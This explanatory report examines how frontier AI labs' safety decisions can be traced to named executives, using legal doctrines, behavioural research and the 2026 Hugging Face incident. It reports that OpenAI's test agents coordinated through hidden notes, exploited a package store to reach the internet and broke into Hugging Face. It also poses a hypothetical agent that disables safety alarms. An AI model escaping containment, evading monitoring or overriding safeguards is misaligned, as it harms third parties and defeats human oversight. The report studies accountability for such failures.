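# Making frontier AI labs' safety decisions traceable to named executives

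## What does it mean to trace a safety decision to a named executive, and why is it asked of AI labs?

Companies that build advanced AI systems regularly decide whether a model is safe enough to train further, test, use inside the company or release to the public. Tracing one of these decisions to a named executive means establishing from evidence who had authority over it, what they knew at the time and why they decided as they did. Outsiders often cannot do this, and in some cases it is doubtful that the company could either.

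Frontier labs, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how the lab assesses severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. According to an OpenAI technical report of August 2026, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations under this framework, and a board committee provides oversight. The decision falls to "OpenAI leadership", which could mean one person or a dozen.

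### The decisions at issue

Public release gets the most attention, but *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, describes it as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. The paper calls for records that also cover the earlier decisions that made the release inevitable, such as which evaluations the lab ran and which incidents it classed as minor.

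Some of those earlier decisions carry their own risks. A lab chooses what to train a model to do. It may then test the model with safeguards off, because testing with them on would understate what the model can do. It may also use the model internally, which is as much a deployment decision as a public launch. Rules written for products may not cover internal use. For example, the European Union's duty to report serious incidents applies once a company places a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

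The decision to class an incident as minor is probably the hardest of these for outsiders to see. Someone on shift may make it in a few minutes, and its only effect is that work continues.

### Knowing, asking and punishing

Suppose a lab releases a model over its own testers' objections, and the model then helps someone cause serious harm. An investigator finds an email in which the head of research approved the release. The email identifies who decided, but it does not oblige the head of research to explain the decision. That duty, called answerability, has to come from a contract, a board that can demand an account, or a regulator with power to call witnesses. The power to penalise is separate from answerability. A board can dismiss an executive, while a court can impose personal liability, which is the executive's own legal exposure as distinct from the company's.

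One person may make a decision, another may have to explain it, and another may be legally liable for it. A chief executive may have to testify about a decision that somebody else made. For some US offences, a court can convict an officer who took no part in the violation, though the rules on this are narrow.

Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "decision owner" for someone with defined authority who can answer afterwards for why a decision went as it did. They argue that a written record supplies answerability but not accountability, which also requires that the explanation can lead to a correction, a change in the institution or a sanction. This slightly overstates what a record supplies, because a document can preserve a name and a reason but cannot make anyone answer questions about them.

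It also matters whether the law treats a safety decision as the company's or an individual's. A company is a legal person, so it can hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Officers, such as the chief executive, run the company, and a board of directors oversees them. A fine on the company comes out of its money, not the officers'.

Most people who make day-to-day safety decisions at a lab are engineers and researchers, not officers or directors. Tracing a decision to an executive therefore usually means finding who made it, and then finding which officer gave that person the authority to make it or wrongly failed to give anyone that authority.

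### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in a series of steps. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. By OpenAI's account, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

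The trouble had started during training runs in May, when agents began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages OpenAI hosted for them. By 26 May they had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI staff then had several chances to intervene. The table is based on the technical report and uses OpenAI's own terms for the people involved.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who, in OpenAI's words |
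|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Staff saw an agent using the message board, and instances of disallowed internet access | "an internal team" |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not have to stop | "on-call response staff" |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, staff took Artifactory offline, blocked known weaknesses and rebuilt it, while those in charge were unaware of what the message board meant | "leaders responsible for incident detection and response" |
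| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations started again | Nobody: the workloads "resumed" |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's production systems by 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that the intruder was its own agents. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly reached a similar view of the delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues report the panel's finding that engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

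This sequence doesn't prove that an executive decided badly. It is possible that no executive decided anything, because the May observation may never have reached one. The on-call staff on 27 June were also in an awkward position, because the hacking they saw happened during a hacking test. The questions for an executive are who set the rules under which on-call staff could let a run continue, and whether the restart on 7 July needed approval and, if so, who gave it.

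The test also ran without some protections. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published on the same day as the technical report, states that the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product can reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It also states that the system OpenAI now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI already monitored many training runs this way before the incident, but not these evaluations. It is not public whether a particular person chose to leave them out or nobody considered the matter.

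On the question of fault, OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post that they "should have". The company also promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests the rules were unclear in July. If so, the restart may have had no decision owner, and even a perfect search of OpenAI's files would not find one.

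The outside review of the incident does not cover the May observation or the decision of 27 June. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident only for the period from 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis concentrates on how the agents worked together.

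The incident also gives a reason for asking this of AI labs in particular. When an employee breaks into another company's servers, investigators can start with the employee. In this case no human directed the individual steps, so the human decisions left to examine are those that set the conditions: what to train, which safeguards to remove, what to monitor, when to stop and when to start again. Those are management decisions, and the people who bore the consequences worked at another company and had no say in them.

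### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in San Francisco Superior Court over the incident. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two legal entities, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and "Does 1-100" as defendants. It does not name any executive.

California procedure lets a plaintiff who does not know a defendant's name sue under a fictitious one and substitute the real name later, and lawyers in the state routinely add a block of Does to their complaints. Including them does not show that Bonta's office, which certainly knew who OpenAI's chief executive was, searched for responsible individuals and failed to find them.

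Bonta defines the two entities and the hundred Does together as "OpenAI", then alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He attributes the attack to "an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. Blaming a culture does not identify who made a decision. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*), and he seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). California could win all of this from the company without learning who let the test continue.

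The allegations about OpenAI's cooperation are more directly relevant to traceability. California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of the full set of incidents. He also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is accurate, the state went to court without the internal documents that would show who knew what between May and July.

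OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major lab has identified. He said OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to. His quoted remarks do not address the claim about which documents OpenAI handed over. The case is weeks old, and its allegations are untested.

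Other states have opened inquiries too. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August and announced it in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The headline names Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but the announcement describes a demand for answers from the company. Several state attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That request may matter more than the headline to anyone who later tries to reconstruct the May-to-July decisions.

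### Florida's subpoena

Florida's inquiry began earlier and concerns a shooting at Florida State University, where a gunman killed two people and wounded six in April 2025. A year later the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI bears responsibility, after prosecutors reviewed the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT. Under Florida law, a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the one who commits it. OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman Kate Waters said that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage illegal activity (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*).

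The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* lists the documents that prosecutors demanded. They asked for a little more than two years of OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users' threats of harm and on cooperation with police, with the date of every policy change. They also asked for organisation charts showing executives, directors, department heads or senior managers on three dates: 1 March 2024, 1 October 2024 and 17 April 2025, the day of the shooting. For the same dates, they asked for a list of everyone working on ChatGPT, with titles or roles.

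An outsider starts this way when there is no decision record to request. Prosecutors can compare the dated policies with the charts to infer who was probably in charge when a policy changed. The method is crude because an organisation chart shows who held a post and who reported to whom, but not who approved a policy or objected to it. A manager who joined in November 2024 and left the following March would not appear on any of the three charts. The published list includes no minutes, approvals or internal messages, although prosecutors could ask for those later.

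No charges against OpenAI or anyone who works there are publicly known. In late September, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described the matter as a probe into possible criminal charges.

Uthmeier has named an executive in a separate civil case, suing both OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. He alleges that they ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). A federal judge has since returned the suit to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the court to bar OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

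A chief executive is easy to identify, but suing Altman does not establish which decisions he made, which he delegated and which never reached him. Florida will need evidence from inside the company to prove its claims about him.

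## When can an officer be held personally responsible for what a company did?

When a company breaks the law, a prosecutor can usually convict its chief executive only by proving that they took part, helped, knew or, in a few areas of law, had the power to stop it and did not. Separate rules decide when the company itself is guilty. Some of these rules require the prosecutor to find a guilty person inside the company, and others do not.

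### How a company becomes guilty in the United States

Most crimes require a state of mind, such as knowledge or intent, which a company doesn't have. US federal courts get round this by treating an employee's crime as the company's. Lawyers call the rule respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". The Supreme Court applied it to crimes in 1909, in a case about a railroad that paid illegal rebates to favoured customers. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers to criminal liability for generative AI, the rule applies only if the employee acted within the scope of the job and meant at least partly to benefit the company.

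Under federal law, a company can generally be convicted for an employee's acts whatever the employee's rank. Some states count only the acts of directors or senior managers, according to the legal survey *Corporations, Directors, And Officers*. A federal prosecutor could therefore convict a frontier lab based on a junior engineer's acts without establishing what any executive knew.

But the rule applies only if at least one employee is guilty of the whole offence. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, a University of Chicago Law Review article, points out that managers could exploit this by dividing the work so that nobody ever knows enough. Something similar happened at the Bank of New England. US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. One customer withdrew more than that on 31 occasions by cashing two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000 (Quimbee's *United States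 v. Bank of New England, N.A*), and the bank filed no reports.

The resulting appeal, the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), is the case usually cited for the theory of collective knowledge, under which a company knows everything its employees know between them. If one teller knew about the cheques and somebody in another department knew the reporting rule, the bank knew both. Prosecutors and courts have used the theory only occasionally, according to Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), and Open Casebook, an online legal textbook, describes courts as divided on whether it is enough. Knowledge is also easier to add up than intent, because two people who each know half the facts may both mean no harm.

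Collective knowledge would suit events like those before the Hugging Face break-in, when one OpenAI team noticed disallowed internet access in May and on-call staff dealt with a security alert in June. A court could combine what these employees knew to decide what the company knew, but that would not establish whether any executive had been told.

### How a company becomes guilty in England

English courts developed a narrower rule, the identification doctrine. When an offence requires a state of mind, the company is guilty only if someone who represents its "directing mind and will" had that state of mind.

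The leading case began in September 1969, when a Tesco supermarket in Northwich advertised a packet of washing powder at 2s 11d, a shilling off the normal price. The discounted packets ran out, an assistant restocked the shelf with full-price ones without telling the manager, and a pensioner had to pay 3s 11d. Tesco was charged under the Trade Descriptions Act 1968. It argued that the fault lay with "another person", the store manager, and that the company had taken all reasonable precautions.

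The House of Lords accepted this defence in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). Lord Reid reasoned that someone who directs a company acts *as* the company, whereas a subordinate only acts for it. A manager can also act as the company if the board gives him full discretion to act independently of its instructions, but Tesco's board had not done so. The store manager took orders from above, with a branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director between him and the board.

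The manager also had to record daily checks in a book that his superiors inspected. That morning's entry read "All special offers O.K.", although he had not checked the washing powder, and he filled in earlier days of the week only after the customer had complained. The magistrates still listed the book as one of the ways Tesco supervised him.

One MP, Charles Fletcher-Cooke, protested that nobody had expected a large concern to escape "simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard (1971), the record of debates in Parliament), but the minister saw no need to act. The complaint persisted. *Corporate criminal liability*, by the Law Commission, the government's law reform adviser for England and Wales, describes how much easier it can be to convict a small company than a large one in which decisions are more diffuse. Even the most senior people in a large company may not count as its directing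 mind. Fieldfisher's *Reform of the law on corporate criminal liability* gives the example of Barclays, whose executives did not qualify because they lacked authority to bind the bank on the issue in question.

Parliament has since replaced most of this. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty of certain economic crimes, such as fraud and bribery, if a "senior manager" committed them while acting within actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends the test to every criminal offence, including computer misuse and health and safety offences (Dechert, *The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). It also applies to certain non-UK companies (O'Melveny, *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). The section came into force on 29 June 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal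 liability*, 2026; Hargreaves, *Section 250*, 2026).

A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing, or making decisions about, all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that practical influence matters more than job titles, so regional managers, heads of division and even senior project managers could qualify. The head of a lab's safety testing might too. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it had good procedures, and prosecutors need not show that the crime was meant to benefit the company. It is unclear how far the law will reach in practice, as prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version when Slaughter and May wrote in May 2026.

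Section 250 makes a company guilty when a senior manager is, but it does not create any new guilt for the manager. It matters for traceability because UK prosecutors now have good reason to work out who really made a decision below board level, and companies have the same reason to find out first. Baker McKenzie's *The New Senior Manager Test* (2026) advises companies to consider who their senior managers are and what offences those people could commit at work. Slaughter and May advise checking that delegation rules, approval processes and committee terms of reference match how decisions are actually made. A lab that did all this would have something close to a list of its decision owners, though its lawyers might well keep the list confidential.

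### Taking part, helping and looking away

An officer is most clearly guilty when they commit the crime themselves. US officers are also liable for crimes they conspire to commit or help others commit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability*. A signature will prove that an executive approved a dangerous model, but their state of mind is harder to prove. Most offences require the person to have known the facts that made the conduct criminal, and an executive who approves a release rarely expects the particular harm that follows.

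Some offences require only recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. Just Security describes several attempts to use such offences against makers of dangerous products. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. The prosecution argued that executives knew of the design flaw and put savings first, but the jury acquitted Ford. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They instead charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming service.

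In the example with the opposite outcome, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her two large dogs killed a neighbour in San Francisco. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs in about 30 earlier incidents, and experts had told her to muzzle them. California's Supreme Court later held that the charge requires awareness of endangering another person's life. Just Security infers that an AI developer might face charges if it refused feasible and widely recognised safeguards after repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent harm. One memo to a release committee falls well short of those conditions.

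To be guilty of aiding someone else's crime, a person must do something to further it and want it to succeed, not just know about it. Just Security compares two prosecutions, though neither was strictly an aiding case. Executives of Backpage, a website full of prostitution adverts, had staff rewrite the adverts to disguise them, and five executives pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after official warnings, but gave those pharmacies the same service as everyone else, and the government dropped the case four days into the trial. A lab that sells a general-purpose model looks much more like FedEx than Backpage. Similarly, a senior US Justice Department official said in August 2025 that developers of neutral software tools who have no criminal intent should not generally be held responsible for other people's misuse.

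An executive cannot escape personal responsibility by arranging not to know. Under the rule of wilful blindness, a US court may treat a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Telling a testing team to stop sending its results is a deliberate step. Failing to ask is not enough, and never reading a 90-page report probably isn't either.

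UK statutes often add another route to personal liability. The Trade Descriptions Act, under which Tesco was charged, also made a director or manager guilty if the company committed the offence with their "consent and connivance" or because of their neglect. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 has a similar clause. Roughly, an officer consents by knowing what is happening and agreeing to it, connives by knowing and letting it continue, and neglects by failing to do something the job required. An officer who knew nothing can be liable only for neglect. The Law Commission therefore wants directors to be liable only for consent or connivance when the company's offence requires intention, knowledge or dishonesty.

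These clauses apply only once the company has committed an offence, which the identification doctrine often made hard to show. Section 250 may therefore expose directors to liability indirectly. If a head of division commits an offence, the company is now guilty of it too, and a director who agreed to it could be liable under the statute's consent clause, if it has one.

### Officers who neither took part nor knew

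In a small part of US law, a court can convict an officer who did not take part in an offence or know about it. This rule, known as the responsible corporate officer doctrine, began with the case of Dotterweich, who ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. A jury convicted him, but not the company, of shipping mislabelled and adulterated drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1943, with four justices dissenting. It reasoned that consumers could not protect themselves against such products, so Congress had put the risk on people "standing in responsible relation to a public danger". The Court declined to define who those people were.

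The Supreme Court was more specific in the case of John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found rodents in Acme's Baltimore warehouse in late 1971. The agency wrote to Park in January 1972, but inspectors found signs of rodents again when they returned in March. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and was convicted and fined $50 on each of five counts.

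In *United States v. Park* (1975), Chief Justice Burger upheld the conviction. On his account, prosecutors have to prove three things about the officer:

1. **Position.** The officer's place in the company carried responsibility for the situation. At Park's trial, Acme's own head of legal affairs read out a by-law giving the chief executive "general and active supervision" of the business.
2. **Power.** The officer had authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly. Park agreed under questioning that sanitation was among the things he was responsible for.
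3. **Failure.** The officer did not prevent or correct it.

An officer can argue in his defense that he was powerless to prevent the violation. If he produces some evidence of this, the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he could have prevented it. Park's lawyers made a similar argument, that with so many shops he could only hire good people and trust them. Burger replied in a footnote that even if nobody could control daily conditions in 874 shops, an executive might still ensure basic cleanliness in 16 warehouses.

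Besides the by-law describing Park's job, the jury saw a letter the FDA had sent him in April 1970 about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse, where mostly the same people were in charge of sanitation. The Court allowed the letter because it showed that Park had notice, before the Baltimore inspection, that his system of delegation was failing. This undercut his excuse for leaving sanitation to others.

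Three justices dissented. Potter Stewart agreed with the majority that an officer could be guilty by being careless, but objected that the trial judge had never told the jury to look for carelessness. In his view, the instructions amounted to telling jurors to convict Park if they thought he was guilty.

Park was fined $250. The case of Jack and Peter DeCoster raised the question of whether an officer can go to prison on the same basis. They were the owner and chief operating officer of Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million hens. In 2010, an estimated 56,000 Americans fell ill with salmonella after eating the company's contaminated eggs. The DeCosters pleaded guilty, and the government accepted that it had found nobody at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated. The judge fined each man $100,000 and sentenced both to three months in prison.

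Judge Murphy (2016), in *United States v. DeCoster*, upheld the sentences on appeal. She wrote that the two men were being held responsible for failing in their own duty to prevent the outbreak, not for their employees' acts. They had seen positive salmonella tests from their barns and hens for years, but apart from one egg test in April 2009, they did not test or divert eggs until July 2010. Quality Egg did have written plans for preventing salmonella, but a government expert found almost no records that anyone had carried them out.

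The three judges did not fully agree. Raymond Gruender supported the sentences only because the DeCosters had been negligent, and wrote that imprisoning officers for other people's violations would raise serious constitutional concerns. C. Arlen Beam would have ruled out prison without proof of a guilty mind. After *DeCoster*, a prosecutor who wants an officer jailed should expect to prove negligence as well as the officer's job title and power.

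The doctrine applies only under particular public-welfare statutes, chiefly the food and drug law and some environmental laws. No such statute is known to cover frontier models as such. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that no existing offence squarely fits what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, and proposes a new one that would apply to the company. Medical products are a partial exception, because the food and drug law covers medical devices, which can include software. An executive selling a diagnostic tool built on a frontier model could therefore in principle be held liable as Park was, but one approving the underlying model probably would not be.

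### Suing officers for money

Civil claims are easier to bring, and an officer who personally directs a wrongful act can owe damages to the people it injures. A company's own stockholders can bring a different kind of claim. Delaware law governs those claims for OpenAI Group PBC, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, because both are incorporated there.

Directors of Delaware companies have had a duty of oversight since the *Caremark* decision of 1996. They must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, and must not consciously ignore the warnings it produces. In January 2023 a Delaware judge held that officers owe the same duty. Stockholders of McDonald's had sued its former global head of human resources, David Fairhurst, for allegedly ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge said that an officer's duty normally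 covers only their own area, while a chief executive's covers the whole company. An officer who sees a serious warning sign must deal with it or report it upward.

The claim is hard to win because the stockholders must show bad faith. An officer who tried but did the job badly has not breached the duty. The suit is also normally derivative, meaning stockholders bring it on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company, not to the people who were hurt. The board usually keeps control over whether to sue. The McDonald's case ended that way within weeks. The court dismissed the claims against the directors, and the claim against Fairhurst then failed because the stockholders had not first asked the board to bring it.

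Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, finds that courts have given little specific guidance on officers' AI-related duties, and suggests they may draw on cases in which outsiders sue companies over AI harms. He expects managers' personal fault to matter less in the long run, as the law focuses more on the company as a whole.

Three arrangements reduce what an officer might pay:

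- **Exculpation.** A Delaware company can write into its charter that certain senior officers owe no damages for mere carelessness. This covers claims that stockholders bring for themselves, but not derivative claims, and it never covers bad faith.
- **Indemnity.** The company can repay an officer's legal costs, and often judgments and fines, if the officer acted in good faith. For a criminal case, the officer must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. Somebody convicted as Park was, without knowing of the violation, might therefore get the fine back. In a derivative suit the company can generally repay only legal costs.
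- **Insurance.** The company can buy cover for its officers even against losses it could not itself repay. Policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but often only after a final judgment, and most cases settle before one.

None of them can shorten a prison sentence.

### One release under every rule

Suppose a Delaware lab has built an agent that runs industrial equipment. A tester reports in a memo that in 6 of 40 trials the agent switched off a safety alarm that was interrupting its task. A release committee of four, chaired by the vice-president for product, reads the memo and approves the release anyway. The chief executive set up the committee but does not attend its meetings. Two months later the agent disables gas alarms at a plant in Ohio and another in Kent, and workers at both are injured.

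| Rule | What somebody would have to prove | A document that could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | Some employee committed an offence in the course of the job, partly to benefit the lab | The vice-president's job description and a launch plan with sales targets |
| Collective knowledge | The tester knew about the alarms, and a salesperson knew that gas plants were buying the agent | The memo and the customer list |
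| Identification doctrine | The vice-president committed an offence, and the board had given her full discretion over releases | The board resolution that delegated the power |
| Senior manager test | The vice-president committed an offence within her authority, and really did run a substantial part of the business | A log of past approvals showing whose view prevailed |
| Direct participation | The vice-president approved the release with the state of mind the offence requires | The signed approval, with her comments on the memo |
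| Aiding | Another executive helped her commit an offence and wanted it to succeed | Messages in which they agree to hide the test results from a customer |
| Wilful blindness | The chief executive suspected a problem and took steps not to learn of it | An email telling the tester to keep results off his desk |
| Consent, connivance or neglect | The lab committed an offence, and a director agreed to it, tolerated it or failed in a duty to prevent it | Board minutes, or a document assigning safety to that director |
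| Responsible corporate officer | The chief executive had the power to prevent the violation and failed to, under a statute that covers the product | The by-laws and a letter about an earlier incident |
| Oversight duty | The vice-president, or the chief executive, ignored a warning in bad faith | The memo's distribution list, and the absence of any reply or follow-up |

Most of the criminal rules depend on an offence that may not exist. In Kent, prosecutors could try the general duty of employers not to endanger the public, but whether it covers releasing software to somebody else's factory is untested. In Ohio they would have to show something like recklessness, and the Pinto verdict suggests that would be hard. The vice-president could say that 34 good trials out of 40 had persuaded her, or that she believed customers would keep a second alarm running. That would be hard to contradict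 if the minutes recorded only "approved", whereas a record of her reasons at the time could help to convict or clear her.

The chief executive is harder to hold personally responsible. If the memo never left the committee, he didn't participate, consent or deliberately ignore the problem. Stockholders could argue that he had no system for hearing about serious test failures, but the committee is evidence that he had one. They would also struggle to get the committee's papers. Since 2025, Delaware law has generally limited stockholders' inspection rights to formal records such as board minutes and material given to the board, and a committee of managers is not a committee of the board.

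If the stockholders manage to sue the vice-president on the lab's behalf and she settles for $20 million, the lab cannot reimburse her, but its insurer can pay the whole sum under a policy the lab bought. She may never have to explain the approval in court.

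## How do companies end up with decisions that nobody seems to have made?

An investigator looking for the officer who made a decision in a large company may instead find thirty people who each did a small part of the work and knew a few of the facts. Sometimes this happens because the company has grown and its staff have specialised, and sometimes because somebody benefits from the confusion.

### Many contributors

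The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he wrote about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official had contributed to the result, and whether that official had acted knowingly and freely.

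If a five-member release committee decides by majority and all five vote to release a model, each member can truthfully say that the release would have gone ahead without their vote. On the view that people cause only what would not have happened without them, none of the members caused the release.

One solution is to count a vote as a cause if it was a necessary part of some group of votes large enough to carry the decision. Any three of the five votes were enough to approve the release, but two were not. Every member's vote belongs to such a group of three, so all five members caused the release. To apply this test, an investigator must find out who voted and how.

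In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), Braham and van Hees argue that theorists are too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible for what a group does. In related work, they distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Fragmentation is probably more common in companies. Before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, one person at OpenAI may have been responsible for leaving the evaluations unmonitored and another for letting a run continue in June. An investigator who looked only for one person who let the agents out might wrongly report that nobody was responsible.

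People also seem to behave worse when they think their own choice makes no difference. Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech tested this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). Some participants decided alone whether to take money and have a laboratory mouse killed, or refuse the money and save the mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and if even one member took the money, the experimenters had eight mice killed. A significantly larger share of people took the money in the groups. Participants' beliefs about what the others would do explained much of the difference, since refusing the money saves no mice if somebody else takes it. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment, which used a charity instead of mice.

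A committee's voting rule affects how easily its members can avoid blame. If any one member can stop a release, nobody who voted for it can say that their vote made no difference.

### Credit goes up and blame comes late

For *Moral Mazes* (1988), the sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers at large American companies. He found that bosses left the details to subordinates and took credit for the results. A boss who sets only a broad target never has to learn about the awkward compromises made to meet it. Blame usually comes later, when an ambitious manager may already have moved to a better job. Managers called this outrunning their mistakes, and they could do it because their companies did little to track who had been responsible for what.

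One of Jackall's examples is a chemical company's coke plant, where the ovens began to weaken in 1975. Restoring them would have cost $6 million, but the chief executive had told managers to put off unnecessary capital spending. Nobody at headquarters refused the repair, but they paid only for small patches until the ovens gave out in 1979. Lawsuits and repairs then cost the company more than $100 million. Someone searching the files afterwards would probably have found four years of reasonable-looking maintenance approvals and no decision to let the ovens fail.

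Jackall's evidence comes from interviews, so it cannot show how often managers delegate to avoid blame. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested whether delegating a decision helps people avoid blame for it. Students in Zurich were put into groups of four, with 20 points to share, each worth 3 Swiss francs (about $2.40 at the time). The first player could give everybody 5 points, or keep 9, give 9 to the second player, and give 1 to each of the other two. In some sessions, the first player could hand the choice to the second player, who could not refuse it. In some sessions, one of the two players who stood to lose could spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

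When a first player delegated the choice and the second player chose unfairly, the second player received most of the punishment and the first player received very little. First players delegated three times as often when punishment was possible as when it was not, though that comparison is based on only 36 first players in one case and 35 in the other.

The experiment had several variations:

- **A die.** First players who left the choice to a die escaped some of the blame, but less than those who left it to a person.
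- **No direct unfair choice.** Some first players could only choose the fair split or delegate. Delegating protected them slightly less.
- **Ten rounds.** With repetition, first players delegated more often, while the others did not become any harsher towards them for it.

Bartling and Fischbacher could also predict punishment fairly well from how much each player's action had changed the probability of the unfair result. Delegating made an unfair split possible, and the second player's choice then made it certain. By the same logic, a chief executive who hands a release decision to a committee will tend to look less responsible than the committee, even if he chose its members and knew how they would probably vote.

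*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with someone else or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. The participants who hired agents could feel less responsible, and the agents could feel that they were only doing what they had been hired to do.

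Delegation does not always have this effect. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), people could choose whether to delegate, and those who kept the decision gave away less than the agents did. Perhaps the people who most wanted the money chose to control it themselves. In an experiment by Szymczak (2026), principals set targets that took some account of fairness, but on average their agents still took money from a third party. The wording of the contract influenced the agents' choices even though nobody could enforce it, which suggests that an executive's instructions can matter a good deal even when someone else makes the final decision.

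### What reaches the top

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers had come to accept damage to these seals. Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged seals, they became more willing to treat the damage as normal, a process she called the normalisation of deviance.

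NASA reviewed each launch at four levels, from its contractors up to headquarters. At each level, managers heard a more condensed version of what the level below had discussed. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that specialisation and summarising can keep information from senior people without anybody trying to hide it.

The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and recommended going ahead. NASA wanted the recommendation in writing. Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site refused to sign it, so a vice-president signed instead. The officials with final authority over the launch didn't hear about the objection beforehand.

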